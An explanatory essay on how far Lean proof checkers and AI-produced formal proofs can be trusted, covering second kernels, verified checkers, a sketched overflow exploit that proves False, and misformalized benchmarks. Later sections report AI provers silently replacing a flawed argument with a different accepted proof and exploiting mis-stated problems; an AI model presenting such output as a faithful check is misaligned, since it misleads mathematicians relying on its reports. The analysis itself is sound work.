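The 36 entries come from far fewer than 36 independent projects. Judging by their names, seven projects have more than one entry, such as a version for web browsers or a translation into Fortran. Con-leche, con-ron and con-agua are written in Lean, Rust and assembly, but they decline the same nine tests, which suggests that they also share an origin. The main table gives only a language and a version for each entry, so a user who wants two unrelated kernels has to investigate their history.

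Authors who never look at each other's code can still make the same mistakes, especially if they work from the same description. Lean's logic has no complete official specification apart from the C++ kernel. When the Arena opened, the only problem it revealed in nanoda was that nanoda accepted "theorems" whose statements were not propositions. Breitner agreed that nobody could use this flaw to prove `False`. He still thought it best for checkers to agree, since there was little to follow besides the official kernel, and Bailey added the check within half an hour.

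This makes checkers more compatible, but it also pushes them to copy the official kernel's behaviour, even where it is wrong. The corner cases without an expected answer help a little, because they let authors deviate where the official behaviour may be an accident. Checkers could also share mistakes if their authors use the same language model to write them.

### How much does a second kernel add?

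Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one in 10,000 of the invalid proofs they receive. These numbers are only for illustration, since nobody has measured such a rate. If the errors are independent, both checkers wrongly accept one proof in 100 million. But suppose a tenth of each checker's wrong acceptances come from faults that both have:

```
independent:      1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000
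a tenth shared:   1/10,000 × 1/10     = 1/100,000
```

Errors that the checkers don't share add less than one in 100 million to the failure rate with shared faults. So a modest overlap makes the pair about a thousand times less reliable than it would be if the checkers' errors were independent, though still ten times more reliable than either checker alone. A third independent checker would reduce the failure rate calculated for independent errors by another factor of 10,000. If the third checker also had the shared faults, it would hardly reduce the other rate.

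In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification for a simplified missile-defence problem, and Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and each of the others gave the right answer more than 99 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as expected if the errors were independent, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

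The students went wrong in the same places independently, because some parts of the problem were harder than others. Proof kernels probably have hard parts too, and nested inductive types are an obvious candidate. Of the nine Arena entries that accept an invalid proof, six accept the same one, a test called `rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested`. These six entries seem to come from four projects, in Rust, Fortran, Vow, C++ and Lean. Judging by its name, the test involves a recursor for a nested type and the rule that any two proofs of a proposition are equal.

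This doesn't measure how many faults the best checkers share, because several of the six are experimental and the Arena chooses difficult tests. But one of the bugs that Lean's developers fixed in August 2026 let the same false proof through both the official kernel and nanoda, which are better tested. An overlap of a tenth is therefore a plausible assumption, even for programs that share no code.

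### When somebody searches for pairs

These probabilities describe proofs that arise by chance, but an attacker chooses which proof to submit. Even if only one invalid proof in 100 million gets past both checkers, an attacker who understands their code may be able to construct it directly.

The attacker needs a single file that both checkers accept. Putting two false proofs in the file, one for each checker, would fail because each checker would reject the proof meant for the other. Some illegal step must get past both checkers, but it can exploit a different fault in each. In the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, Lean's kernel left part of a definition unchecked, so that part could contain any term that an outdated version of nanoda would accept.

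If one checker has five undiscovered faults and the other has four, there are 20 possible pairs, and an attacker needs only one that works. The faults in most pairs probably can't be combined, since they affect different parts of the logic. But the source code of both checkers is public, so an attacker can run them privately as often as necessary and send the recipient only the attempt that succeeds.

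Adding a third, independently developed kernel makes an attack harder, because all three kernels must then accept the same illegal step. Anyone who keeps the exported proof can also check it again later with kernels that didn't exist at the time of the attack.

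## Can a proof checker itself be proved correct?

Tests and second kernels reveal a fault only when somebody tries an input that triggers it. A correctness proof covers every input, including those an attacker would choose. To show that a checker never accepts a proof of `False`, one needs three theorems:

1. The logic is consistent, so no derivation ends in `False`.
2. The checking algorithm follows the logic, so it accepts only what the rules allow.
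3. The machine code follows the algorithm, so the compiled program gives the same answers.

Each theorem rules out different faults. Girard's paradox showed that the first was false for Martin-Löf's 1971 type theory. The second failed because of the phantom-parameter bug behind the false Collatz disproof, and the third failed because of the memory error in Lean's runtime. Somebody still has to read the definitions in these theorems, because proving that a checker follows its rules doesn't help if the definitions state the wrong rules.

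### Getting around Gödel

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. This affects only the first of the three theorems. Lean could prove that its kernel follows Lean's rules, because that doesn't imply that the rules are consistent.

In a 2006 paper on the self-verification of HOL Light, John Harrison described HOL Light's logic and a model of its kernel inside HOL Light itself, and gave two consistency proofs. The first omits the axiom of infinity, which asserts that an infinite collection exists, from the logic being checked. Full HOL Light can prove that this weaker version is consistent. The second keeps that axiom and adds another to the host system, which asserts that a much larger universe of sets exists. With this addition, HOL Light can prove that ordinary HOL Light is consistent.

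In both cases, the system used for the proof is stronger than the system being verified. Harrison's model of the kernel left out the rules for adding definitions, and he didn't prove anything about the OCaml code that actually runs.

### Candle, from the logic to the machine code

Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell proved all three theorems for Candle, a version of HOL Light that they presented in 2022. They did the proofs in HOL4, a separate proof assistant with nearly the same logic.

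Candle builds on work by Kumar and others. *Isabelle's Metalogic* (Nipkow and Roßkopf, 2021) reports that they formalised higher-order logic, including its rules for definitions, proved it sound, and produced a verified kernel in machine language. The soundness proof interprets each type as a non-empty set and each function type as a set of functions. Under this interpretation, every inference rule preserves truth and `False` isn't true, so `False` can't be derived. HOL4 can't prove that a large enough universe of sets exists, so the theorem assumes it.

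The proof of the second theorem first defines the kernel's functions as mathematical functions in HOL4. For TRANS, the rule that chains two equations, the proof has to show that the function returns nothing if the middle terms differ.

The third theorem uses CakeML, a programming language related to OCaml, whose developers verified its compiler in HOL4. A tool translates the kernel's functions into CakeML and proves that each translation computes the same results. The compiler's correctness theorem guarantees that the machine code behaves like the source program, except that it may stop early if it runs out of memory. The developers also ran the compiler on its own source code inside HOL4's logic, so they didn't need an unverified compiler to build it.

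Candle's correctness proof also rules out forged theorems, which a hole in the host language could allow in an LCF system. It shows that a user's program can obtain a theorem only by calling the kernel's functions. Such a program can still print any text, including a fake theorem, so the final guarantee covers only facts that the kernel itself exports, all of which are valid in higher-order logic.

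Users of Candle still have to trust HOL4's check of the correctness proof, CakeML's description of the processor, and the operating system that loads the program and handles its input and output. They no longer have to trust the OCaml compiler or read the kernel's code. But Candle only checks proofs from HOL Light, whose kernel is far easier to verify than Lean's because it is tiny and has no built-in inductive types.

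### Milawa and Metamath Zero

Milawa did this earlier, with a simpler logic. Its original Lisp kernel accepts only very detailed proofs. In his 2009 doctoral thesis, Jared Davis used this kernel to verify a second checker that allows larger steps, by proving that the second checker accepts only formulas the first could also prove. Milawa then switches to the second checker, uses it to verify a third, and continues until it has a fairly powerful prover.

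This ensures only that the later checkers are as trustworthy as the first. Myreen and Davis later used HOL4 to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that the original kernel follows it, and that the Lisp system underneath is correct down to the machine code. HOL4's logic is much stronger than Milawa's, so they didn't need an extra assumption about sets.

Mario Carneiro designed Metamath Zero to verify its own machine code. Its logic is simple, and users supply the axioms, so there is no single consistency theorem to prove. In 2020 he reported that the verifier could check Metamath's main library in under 200 milliseconds. A year later Nipkow and Roßkopf described his correctness proof as still in progress.

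### MetaRocq and the assumption of normalization

MetaRocq, which was called MetaCoq until Coq became Rocq, is a type checker for Rocq that Matthieu Sozeau and his colleagues wrote and verified in Rocq. They proved that it accepts every term that Rocq's typing rules allow and no others.

The proof assumes normalization, meaning that every well-typed expression reaches a final form after finitely many steps. The checker compares expressions by computing them, so without normalization it might never finish. But normalization also implies consistency. A proof of `False` without hypotheses would compute to a final form that starts with a constructor of `False`, and `False` has none. If Rocq could prove normalization, it could therefore prove its own consistency, so MetaRocq has to assume normalization.

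MetaRocq's theorem also assumes that Rocq's termination test for recursive functions works, as an earlier version of *Lean4Lean* points out. A recent bug in that test let users define a number equal to its own successor, and the theorem would not have ruled this bug out.

When Carneiro wrote that version, MetaRocq couldn't yet check Rocq's standard library because it didn't support one form of polymorphism or the rule that f equals the function x ↦ f x. The project has verified one step on the way to machine code, called erasure, which removes types and proofs from a program before it runs. According to the published version of *Lean4Lean*, MetaRocq's developers found a bug in Rocq while working on the theorem that unused hypotheses can be dropped.

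### How much of Lean4Lean has a proof?

Lean4Lean contains a full checker for Lean, written in Lean, and a partial proof that it is correct. Carneiro got the program working first so that people could use it on real libraries while he worked on the theorems. MetaRocq took the opposite approach, with more theorems about a checker that covered less of the language.

The proof relates two descriptions of Lean's expressions. The kernel uses a type with 12 constructors, including ones for large numbers and projections. For the theory, Carneiro defined a simpler type with six constructors, in which the number 3 is written as three applications of `succ` to `zero`. A term counts as well typed if it translates into the simpler language and the translation obeys the typing rules.

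Most of the kernel's functions call one another in circles. Carneiro found that he could break every circle at one of four functions: one that infers types, one that compares expressions, and two that evaluate them. Each of the four has its own specification. For example, if the comparison function returns "true" for two well-typed expressions, they must be equal under the rules. Carneiro has proved that all four functions meet their specifications, apart from the gaps described below.

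Lean4Lean's correctness proof can't assume normalization, as MetaRocq's does, because normalization is false for Lean. Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand constructed a well-typed expression whose evaluation never ends. Carneiro therefore made the checker stop with an error after 1,000 nested calls to the four functions, a limit high enough to check all of Mathlib. The theorem applies only when the checker gives an answer.

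Lean is also harder to analyse than Rocq because it has a rule that any two proofs of the same proposition are equal. To apply this rule, the kernel has to know what the two terms prove, so equality depends on types. But types also depend on equality, because a term that has one type also has every type equal to that one. Rocq's basic comparison doesn't need types, so the MetaRocq proof avoids this circularity. In Lean, the circularity is why Carneiro hasn't been able to repair his earlier proof that all types of a term are equal, a result the verification needs.

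These parts were still missing from the published version:

- everything related to inductive types, including a definition of which recursors and equations they should generate;
- projections;
- the theorem that all types of a term are equal, and related facts about function types and universes;
- the function that adds a new definition or theorem to the environment.

The last gap is serious because people can't use a kernel without adding declarations. So far, Carneiro has shown that Lean4Lean works as a type checker if the list of earlier definitions is correct and doesn't change.

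Several of the bugs from the summer of 2026 fall into these gaps. The phantom-parameter bug concerned inductive types, the bug with leftover assumptions concerned adding declarations, and the bug with unclassified types concerned projections. Lean4Lean had the phantom-parameter bug too, but this did not make anything Carneiro had proved false. In the copy of the Lean Kernel Arena from 28 November 2026, Lean4Lean rejects the test based on that bug because the code was repaired, not because a proof was finished.

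The theorem also doesn't cover wrong rejections. Lean4Lean rejects seven valid Arena tests. One is an export called `navier-stokes-euler`, which it checks for 76 seconds before rejecting.

### A bug found by failing to prove a theorem

Even an incomplete proof has been useful. The kernel often needs to know whether an expression contains unbound variables, which refer to something outside the expression. To avoid searching the expression each time, Lean stores a 20-bit number with it that gives the range of these variables. While trying to prove that this number is always right, Carneiro found that 20 bits are too few for very large values.

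The code did check for overflow, but it used a Lean function that prints an error message and then continues with a default value. The default here was 0, the worst possible value, because it made the kernel proceed as if there were no variables.

*Lean4Lean* describes how to exploit a similar overflow in universe levels. The exploit repeatedly replaces a level variable u with max(0, u), which has the same value. After about 16.8 million repetitions, the count overflows and the kernel no longer detects that the expression contains u. It then treats the expression as equal to one built the same way from another variable v, although u and v can stand for different levels. This makes the universe of propositions equal to the universe of ordinary data types.

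If the type `Bool` is also a proposition, its two elements, `true` and `false`, are proofs of the same proposition, so Lean treats them as equal. But the library contains a proof that they differ, and the contradiction proves `False`.

Lean's developers fixed the bug by making the program crash on overflow. This protects users but leaves a problem for the correctness proof. In Lean's logic, the visible definition of the stored number still has a 20-bit limit, while the true number has none. Carneiro's proof assumes that the two always agree, which is false for huge expressions, even though the running program can never produce one. He calls the assumption unsound. Until somebody removes it, Lean's acceptance of his proof is weaker evidence than it appears.

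The verification also led to a stricter check on `Nat.add`, which the kernel's fast arithmetic assumes to be ordinary addition. Lean4Lean tests whether the definition satisfies a + 0 = a and a + succ n = succ (a + n). The official kernel didn't do this, although exploiting the omission would have required replacing Lean's most basic library file.

Carneiro copied the structure of the C++ kernel closely, so a proof about Lean4Lean is also evidence about the official kernel. The proof can't rule out bugs that exist only in the C++ code. It also doesn't cover the third theorem, because Lean4Lean depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a buffer overflow in that runtime, found by running a verified compression program on large numbers of unusual inputs.

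### Checking Isabelle's proofs one at a time

Nipkow and Roßkopf wrote a separate checker for the proof terms that Isabelle can produce, and proved in Isabelle/HOL that it accepts a proof only if the rules of Isabelle's underlying logic allow it. They decided not to verify Isabelle's kernel itself, which is multithreaded and optimised for speed. Multithreading had already caused one soundness problem.

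The definition of the logic takes about 300 lines. The abstract type of theorems in Isabelle's kernel takes about 2,500 lines, not counting the code for terms and types that it relies on. The whole development is 10,000 lines, but a reader who trusts Isabelle to check the correctness proof needs to read only the definition of the logic and about 150 lines of unverified code that connect the checker to Isabelle.

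The checker was slow. In 2021 it processed all 55,000 lines of Isabelle's set theory in 25 minutes, but it took 26 minutes for 10,000 lines of Isabelle/HOL, about 12 per cent of the main library. Isabelle/HOL relies heavily on type classes, which group types that share operations such as addition, and the checker looked up the information it needed in long lists.

The checker's correctness proof doesn't cover the consistency of the logic. The checker also treats definitions of constants and types as axioms, without checking them for circularity. It could therefore have accepted a proof of `False` from the circular definitions that Kunčar and Popescu found in Isabelle, since each step of such a proof follows the rules.

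| Project | Logic is consistent | Algorithm follows logic | Machine code follows algorithm | Proved in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candle | Yes, if a large enough universe of sets exists | Yes | Yes | HOL4 |
| Milawa | Yes | Yes | Yes | Milawa and HOL4 |
| Metamath Zero | Depends on the user's axioms | In progress in 2021 | In progress in 2021 | Metamath Zero |
| MetaRocq | Follows from assumed normalization | Yes, for much of Rocq, with the termination test assumed | Partly | Rocq |
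| Lean4Lean | On paper, for an older version of the logic | Partly, without inductive types | No | Lean |
| Isabelle checker | No | Yes, for single proofs | No | Isabelle/HOL |

### Isn't this circular?

Lean checks the proof that Lean4Lean is correct. If Lean's kernel has a soundness bug, it could accept this proof even if Lean4Lean has the same bug. Moving the proof to another system only raises the same question about that system. Nipkow and Roßkopf acknowledge this, writing that "one has to trust some theorem prover to start with".

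A correctness proof can't remove all doubt, but trying to write one can expose faults. When Carneiro failed to prove that the stored number was right, he worked backwards from the failure to an exploit that anyone could run. The exploit was evidence of the bug whether or not Lean's kernel was sound.

A finished correctness proof also gives some evidence that the checker is correct. If a verified checker has a bug that the theorem should have excluded, the host must have accepted a false theorem, so the host has a bug too and the correctness proof relies on it. An honest author is very unlikely to rely on such a bug by accident. For example, a bug in the host's treatment of nested inductive types is harmless if the correctness proof doesn't use the faulty case. Other people can also re-check the proof with other kernels.

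Using a different host makes such a coincidence even less likely. It is reasonable to verify Candle in HOL4, even though HOL4's kernel is several times as long as HOL Light's, because HOL4 has to check only one theorem correctly, while Candle has to check every proof it is given correctly.

This argument fails if whoever wrote the correctness proof is dishonest, because someone who knew of a bug in Lean's kernel could use it to "prove" that a faulty checker is correct. A correctness proof also can't reveal a mistake in the description of the logic if the checker follows the mistaken rule. Finding such a mistake requires the consistency theorem or a careful reader.

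### Translating proofs into a simpler logic

One could translate Lean's proofs into a simpler logic and check them there, instead of verifying a checker for all of Lean. The translator can be long and complicated, because the simpler logic's checker rejects its output if a step is wrong. But someone has to confirm that the translated statement means the same as the original.

Dedukti is a small checker designed for proofs from many systems. Its logic has little more than functions whose result types may depend on their inputs. To represent another logic, a user declares its basic symbols and adds rewriting rules, such as replacing m + succ n with succ (m + n). These declarations and rules become part of the trusted base, since a bad rule can make the system inconsistent.

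Some of Lean's rules are hard to express as rewriting rules. For example, Lean treats two proofs of the same proposition as equal because of their types, whereas a rewriting rule applies based on the form of an expression. *Lean4Less* (Vaishnav, 2025) presents a method for translating Lean into smaller theories without such rules. Vaishnav's doctoral thesis (2026), supervised by Frédéric Blanqui, one of Dedukti's main developers, covers Lean's type theory and proof translation.

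The method makes hidden steps explicit. Suppose h and h' are proofs of the same proposition, x has type P h, and the next step needs something of type P h'. Lean's kernel treats h and h' as equal and accepts x. The translated proof instead converts x to type P h' with a cast, which uses an axiom that any two proofs of a proposition are equal. The checker no longer needs code for this rule, and anyone can read the axiom.

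Inductive types need a different translation. When Breitner proposed moving nested types out of Lean's kernel in 2024, Carneiro asked for a precise description of their meaning and ideally a proof that they reduce soundly to something better understood. He also showed how to express trees and lists of trees without nesting. A simplified version is:

```
inductive Kind where
  | tree
  | list

inductive Gen : Kind → Type where
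  | node : Gen .list → Gen .tree
  | nil  : Gen .list
  | cons : Gen .tree → Gen .list → Gen .list
```

`Gen` defines both types at once. `Gen .tree` is the type of trees, and `Gen .list` is the type of lists of trees. Carneiro's 2019 thesis goes further and reduces the inductive types of the older Lean logic to a small fixed collection, the most important being the W-type, a general type of trees. A checker for that collection wouldn't have to generate a new recursor for each definition a user writes.

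The translation must also supply a recursor for the original type and show that it satisfies the expected equations. If an equation holds as a theorem but not by computation, later proofs that rely on it need casts, as in Vaishnav's method. These casts make the proofs longer and bring back the performance problem of Lean 3's translation.

Speed matters less if the translation is a second check that runs after Lean has accepted a definition. Breitner's project lean-inductive-models eventually aims to translate Lean's declarations into simpler ones and have a simpler, verified kernel check the result. A definition like the one in the false Collatz disproof would then have a meaningless term where a number belongs. If the translator kept the term, that kernel would reject it, and if the translator dropped it, the proof of `False` would lose the step it depended on.

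## Does the checked statement say what was meant?

Even a kernel without bugs will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. The text on the screen can differ in meaning from the term the kernel checked, or the term can differ from what people had in mind.

### When the screen is misleading

A kernel works on terms, but people read the text that a separate program prints from them. The printer omits most of the detail because full terms are too long to read. If typing a printed formula back into the proof assistant can produce a different formula, readers cannot tell from the screen what the kernel proved. Freek Wiedijk called this Pollack-inconsistency, after Randy Pollack, whose 1998 essay asked how one can believe a machine-checked proof. A Pollack-inconsistent system can display an absurd theorem even if its kernel is correct, because the displayed text stands for a different statement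 that is true.

One example is Rute's theorem "1 + 0 = 0", in which the plus sign stands for multiplication. In Lean, the plus sign is shorthand for a function that takes the method of adding as an argument. The elaborator fills in this argument, and the printer leaves it out again. Without the type arguments, the versions look like this:

```
on the screen:        1 + 0 = 0
in an ordinary file:  HAdd.hAdd (instHAdd instAddNat) 1 0 = 0
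in Rute's file:       HAdd.hAdd (instHAdd instNatAdd) 1 0 = 0
```

`instAddNat` is the library's addition, and `instNatAdd` is the name Rute gave to multiplication. Users can tell Lean to show the hidden arguments, but they would then have to notice that "Add" and "Nat" are swapped in a name somewhere in a much longer formula.

One remedy for Pollack-inconsistency is to have the printer parse its own output and add detail if the result differs from the original term. This wouldn't catch the misleading statement of Rute's theorem, because the plus sign stands for multiplication in his file and Lean would parse the text back into the same term. The text has to be parsed by a copy of Lean that the proof's author hasn't influenced, as Comparator's challenge file is.

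### Subtraction, debts and shortest periods

Even a reader who knows exactly which term the kernel checked can misunderstand it. Functions in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type, so the library assigns values where mathematicians would object to the question. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0. Dividing 2 by 0 also gives 0, as does taking the real square root of −1. These conventions are consistent and often convenient, but they change the meaning of innocent-looking statements:

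```
theorem equal_if_no_difference (a b : Nat) (h : a - b = 0) : a = b
theorem never_in_debt (savings spending : Nat) : 0 ≤ savings - spending
```

The first theorem is false, because 2 − 3 = 0 and 2 is not 3. The second is true for every amount of spending and has a trivial proof, but it has nothing to do with whether anyone is in debt. With integers instead, the first theorem would be true and the second false.

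Hypotheses that contradict each other are harder to spot. Here is the beginning of a theorem about a sequence W whose shortest period is N:

```
theorem about_shortest_period (W : Nat → Nat) (N : Nat) (positive : 0 < N)
    (repeats  : ∀ i, W (i + N) = W i)
    (shortest : ∀ M, M < N → ¬ ∀ i, W (i + M) = W i) : ...
```

The last hypothesis is meant to rule out any shorter period M. But M can be 0, and every sequence is unchanged after a shift of 0 places. So no sequence satisfies the hypotheses, and any conclusion follows from them. Adding the condition 0 < M repairs the statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes this mistake in an early version of CombiBench, a collection of 100 combinatorics problems in Lean.

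### An audit of five benchmarks

CombiBench is a benchmark, a set of problems that developers use to compare learned provers (trained models that write formal proofs). Lean checks every proof, which makes scores on such benchmarks look unusually reliable. But Lean can't check whether a formal problem means the same as the original, and most benchmark authors use language models to translate problems from textbooks and competitions into Lean.

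Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited CombiBench and four other benchmarks, miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath and ProverBench. Other groups had published modified copies of some of them, so the audit covered 13 versions with 10,318 problems in total. The team wrote checkers that search the statements for suspicious patterns. For instance, a checker reports a subtraction a − b of natural numbers only if Lean's tactics fail to prove from the hypotheses that b is at most a. Other checkers look for concrete values that refute a statement, or for hypotheses that nothing can satisfy.

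The checkers reported 4,833 findings, mostly of these kinds:

| What the checker found | Findings |
|---|---|
| Division by something that might be zero | 1,518 |
| Subtraction of natural numbers that might stop at zero | 796 |
| A function such as the square root or logarithm, possibly outside its usual domain | 540 |
| Division of whole numbers, which drops the remainder | 538 |
| An axiom or a gap | 199 |
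| A counterexample to the statement | 79 |

Most of these are only warnings, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions against reading 4,833 as a count of mathematical errors. The team could certify 398 of the findings mechanically, for example with a counterexample or a proof that the hypotheses are contradictory. Even the 398 should be read with care, because half appear to be axioms in ProverBench alone, and a defect that survived in several copies of a benchmark is counted several times. FormalMath, the largest of the five, had 141 certified issues among 5,560 problems, or about one for every 40.

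The checkers can't compare a statement with the original problem. One Lean version states an inequality but omits the second half of the exercise, which was to determine when the two sides are equal. One of the original problems in ProverBench was itself wrong. It gives a formula for all whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, but with two variables swapped, so the formula fails for x = 0 and y = 1.

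Deciding whether a missing hypothesis matters takes mathematical work, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues seem to have made a mistake about one in their audit. The exercise, from ProofNet, is to prove that for any linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V, there is a subspace U of V that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T and that T maps onto the whole range of T. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional", which they present as necessary for the theorem. But with the axiom of choice, every subspace of any vector space has a complement, and any complement of the null space is such a U. The Lean statement is therefore more general than the exercise and still true.

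The team also tested language models on 92 problems for which they knew the correct verdicts. GPT-5.2 found 91 per cent of the errors, but only 24 per cent of its warnings were correct. It was worst at spotting mistakes in the original problems, and only slightly better at spotting errors in the translation of the goal or the premises. A model like this can help people decide what to read first, but it can't replace human readers.

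Wrong statements distort provers' scores in both directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two learned provers on 20 problems with certified defects that made them impossible to prove, and neither solved any. After the team corrected the statements, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. In ProofNet, many statements were weaker than the original exercises, and the provers scored lower on the repaired versions. The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score doesn't show that the problems are sound. Twenty problems are too few to estimate how far published scores are off.

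### Erdős problem 124

Lean users have translated many of the mathematician Paul Erdős's hundreds of open problems into Lean. In late 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved the Lean version of problem 124 without human help. The problem asks whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of certain fixed bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, using no power of the same base twice. It becomes much easier if 1 counts as a power of each base, and the Lean version lacked the condition that rules this out.

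Lean correctly accepted the proof, but the proof didn't answer the question Erdős had intended. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, nobody noticed the misformalization, or faulty translation into Lean, until the prover Aristotle found a trivial proof. The same project revealed that the formal statement of problem 56 lacked a hypothesis and that the one for problem 480 required m instead of n to be nonzero. Learned provers are therefore quite good at exposing wrong statements, provided that people reread the statement when a proof is surprisingly easy.

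### Which Navier–Stokes problem did OpenAI solve?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether smooth motion can break down. The institute's official description, written by Charles Fefferman, gives four statements to choose from. A and B are the claims that a fluid that starts moving smoothly always continues to do so if no outside force acts on it. C and D are the claims that for some smooth initial motion and some smooth outside force, no smooth solution exists for all time. B and D are the versions for a fluid whose motion is periodic in space.

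OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) claims that an internal AI system proved C and D. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and its speed grows without bound in a finite time while its energy stays finite. A excludes outside forces, so A and C could both be true. OpenAI's theorem answers the official question, but anyone who has heard only that "fluids can blow up" may wrongly think it applies to a fluid with no outside force acting on it.

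OpenAI published a paper and a Lean version of the proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* regards the Lean code as the most important part, because anyone can check it without taking the company's word. This is true of the proof, but somebody still has to compare the Lean statement with Fefferman's text. OpenAI reports that formalization and verification took GPT-6 Astra 17 hours, and its announcement doesn't name anyone who made that comparison. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine he was thrilled that the problem was solved, but that isn't a review of the Lean statement.

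A reviewer would have to check, among other things, the formal definitions of a smooth force, finite energy and a solution. The definition of a solution needs particular care because C asserts that no solution exists. If it accidentally included a condition that nothing can satisfy, C would be trivially true. I know of no evidence that OpenAI's statement has this fault, but Lean would not detect it.

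### When the paper and the Lean proof disagree

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (October 2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compare OpenAI's paper with its Lean code. They accept that the code proves the theorem, but object that it uses a different argument from the paper's, so Lean hasn't checked the paper's argument.

One of their two main examples is an estimate in the paper's equation 8.19. It concerns a periodic function F of two variables, and the function N⁻¹F obtained by undoing a derivative in a fixed direction. Both proofs bound the first m derivatives of N⁻¹F by derivatives of F, but they need different numbers of them:

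```
paper:  m derivatives of N⁻¹F  ≤  constant × (m + 4 derivatives of F)
Lean:   m derivatives of N⁻¹F  ≤  constant × (m + 5 derivatives of F)
```

These numbers come from splitting F into waves. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its wave of frequency k has size at most about 1/|k|^(m+4). Taking m derivatives multiplies this by up to |k|^m, and undoing the derivative in the fixed direction can multiply it by another factor of |k|. This leaves 1/|k|³, which has a finite sum over all frequencies in two dimensions. The Lean proof sums 1/|k|⁴ instead, so it requires one more derivative and proves a weaker estimate.

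The paper's sum does converge, so this difference looks harmless. But Lean has not checked the estimate as the paper states it, so a mathematician who wants to use that estimate elsewhere can't cite the Lean code for it.

The other example, in equation 10.19, is a bound on a term that involves the fluid's pressure. The Lean version contains a quantity that the paper's version lacks, and its proof uses different inequalities. Bastounis and colleagues consider the two bounds hard to compare. Both are steps towards showing that two solutions must be the same.

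The study doesn't claim that the paper's proof is wrong, though its title could easily give that impression. So could the screenshots in which GPT-6 Astra confirms the discrepancies after the researchers tell it what they suspect. The researchers also traced both discrepancies through the paper and the code by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming.

They blame the way people use models to translate proofs. The model revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it, and any accepted proof counts as a success, however little it resembles the original. In a small test, the researchers asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a flawed argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT returned a correct proof with the correct factors. Someone who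 saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was valid.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem (deciding whether a program ever stops). Their argument applies to a method that must work for every possible text, so a specialist can still compare one paper with one Lean file, as their own study shows. Tools for this are beginning to appear. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026), for example, presents LeanTrail as a way to audit how a paper and its Lean code correspond.

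### Seventeen million lines and one short statement

The Riemann hypothesis is much easier to state than the Navier–Stokes problem. Riemann's zeta function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros are complex numbers with real part 1/2. Mathlib's version, slightly rearranged, is:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →
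    s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The condition with n excludes the negative even numbers. The condition s ≠ 1 excludes the point 1, where the zeta function is undefined but Lean still has to assign a value.

Everything else depends on the definition of `riemannZeta`. When the real part of s is greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum of 1/n^s over all positive whole numbers n. If a careless author used this sum as the definition for every s, 1/4 would count as a zero with the wrong real part, because the sum grows without limit at s = 1/4 and Lean's library gives such sums the value 0. Anyone could then disprove the formal statement in a few lines without disproving the Riemann hypothesis itself.

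Mathlib's definition avoids this problem. The library contains proofs that `riemannZeta` agrees with the sum wherever the sum converges, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, these two properties determine the function everywhere except at 1, which the hypothesis excludes. The formal statement also predates Alpöge's proof by more than a year and a half. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the statement as part of a larger project that also included a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions.

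On 12 November 2026, eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean". Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* summarises them as whether the statement is correct, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement of 21 November, goes through the same questions. The Lean Focused Research Organisation (Lean FRO) and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the joint statement.

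On the first question, the communities point out that the statement is Mathlib's own and that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same export file. Volunteers then wrote a file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two tools, Comparator and the comparison mode of the checker con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly this statement. Several proof checkers, including Lean's official kernel, accepted the export. According to the joint statement, con-leche and the related checker con-ron come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

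Alpöge's library also contains a generalized Riemann hypothesis, for a family of functions related to zeta. The joint statement certifies only the original hypothesis. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT used con-leche to compare five theorems, some about the generalized hypothesis, with their intended statements. He found no axioms beyond the usual three. He also had lean4lean check all 175,187 files, and it accepted them after he raised a computation limit that five files had exceeded.

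The accounts differ slightly on when the official kernel finished. The joint statement lists it among the checkers that had accepted the exported proof by 21 November. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that in Sutherland's log the official kernel was still checking the full export a day later. Someone else's run had probably finished earlier. Independent checkers had accepted the whole export by then, so the delay was no reason to doubt the proof.

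### What has happened since

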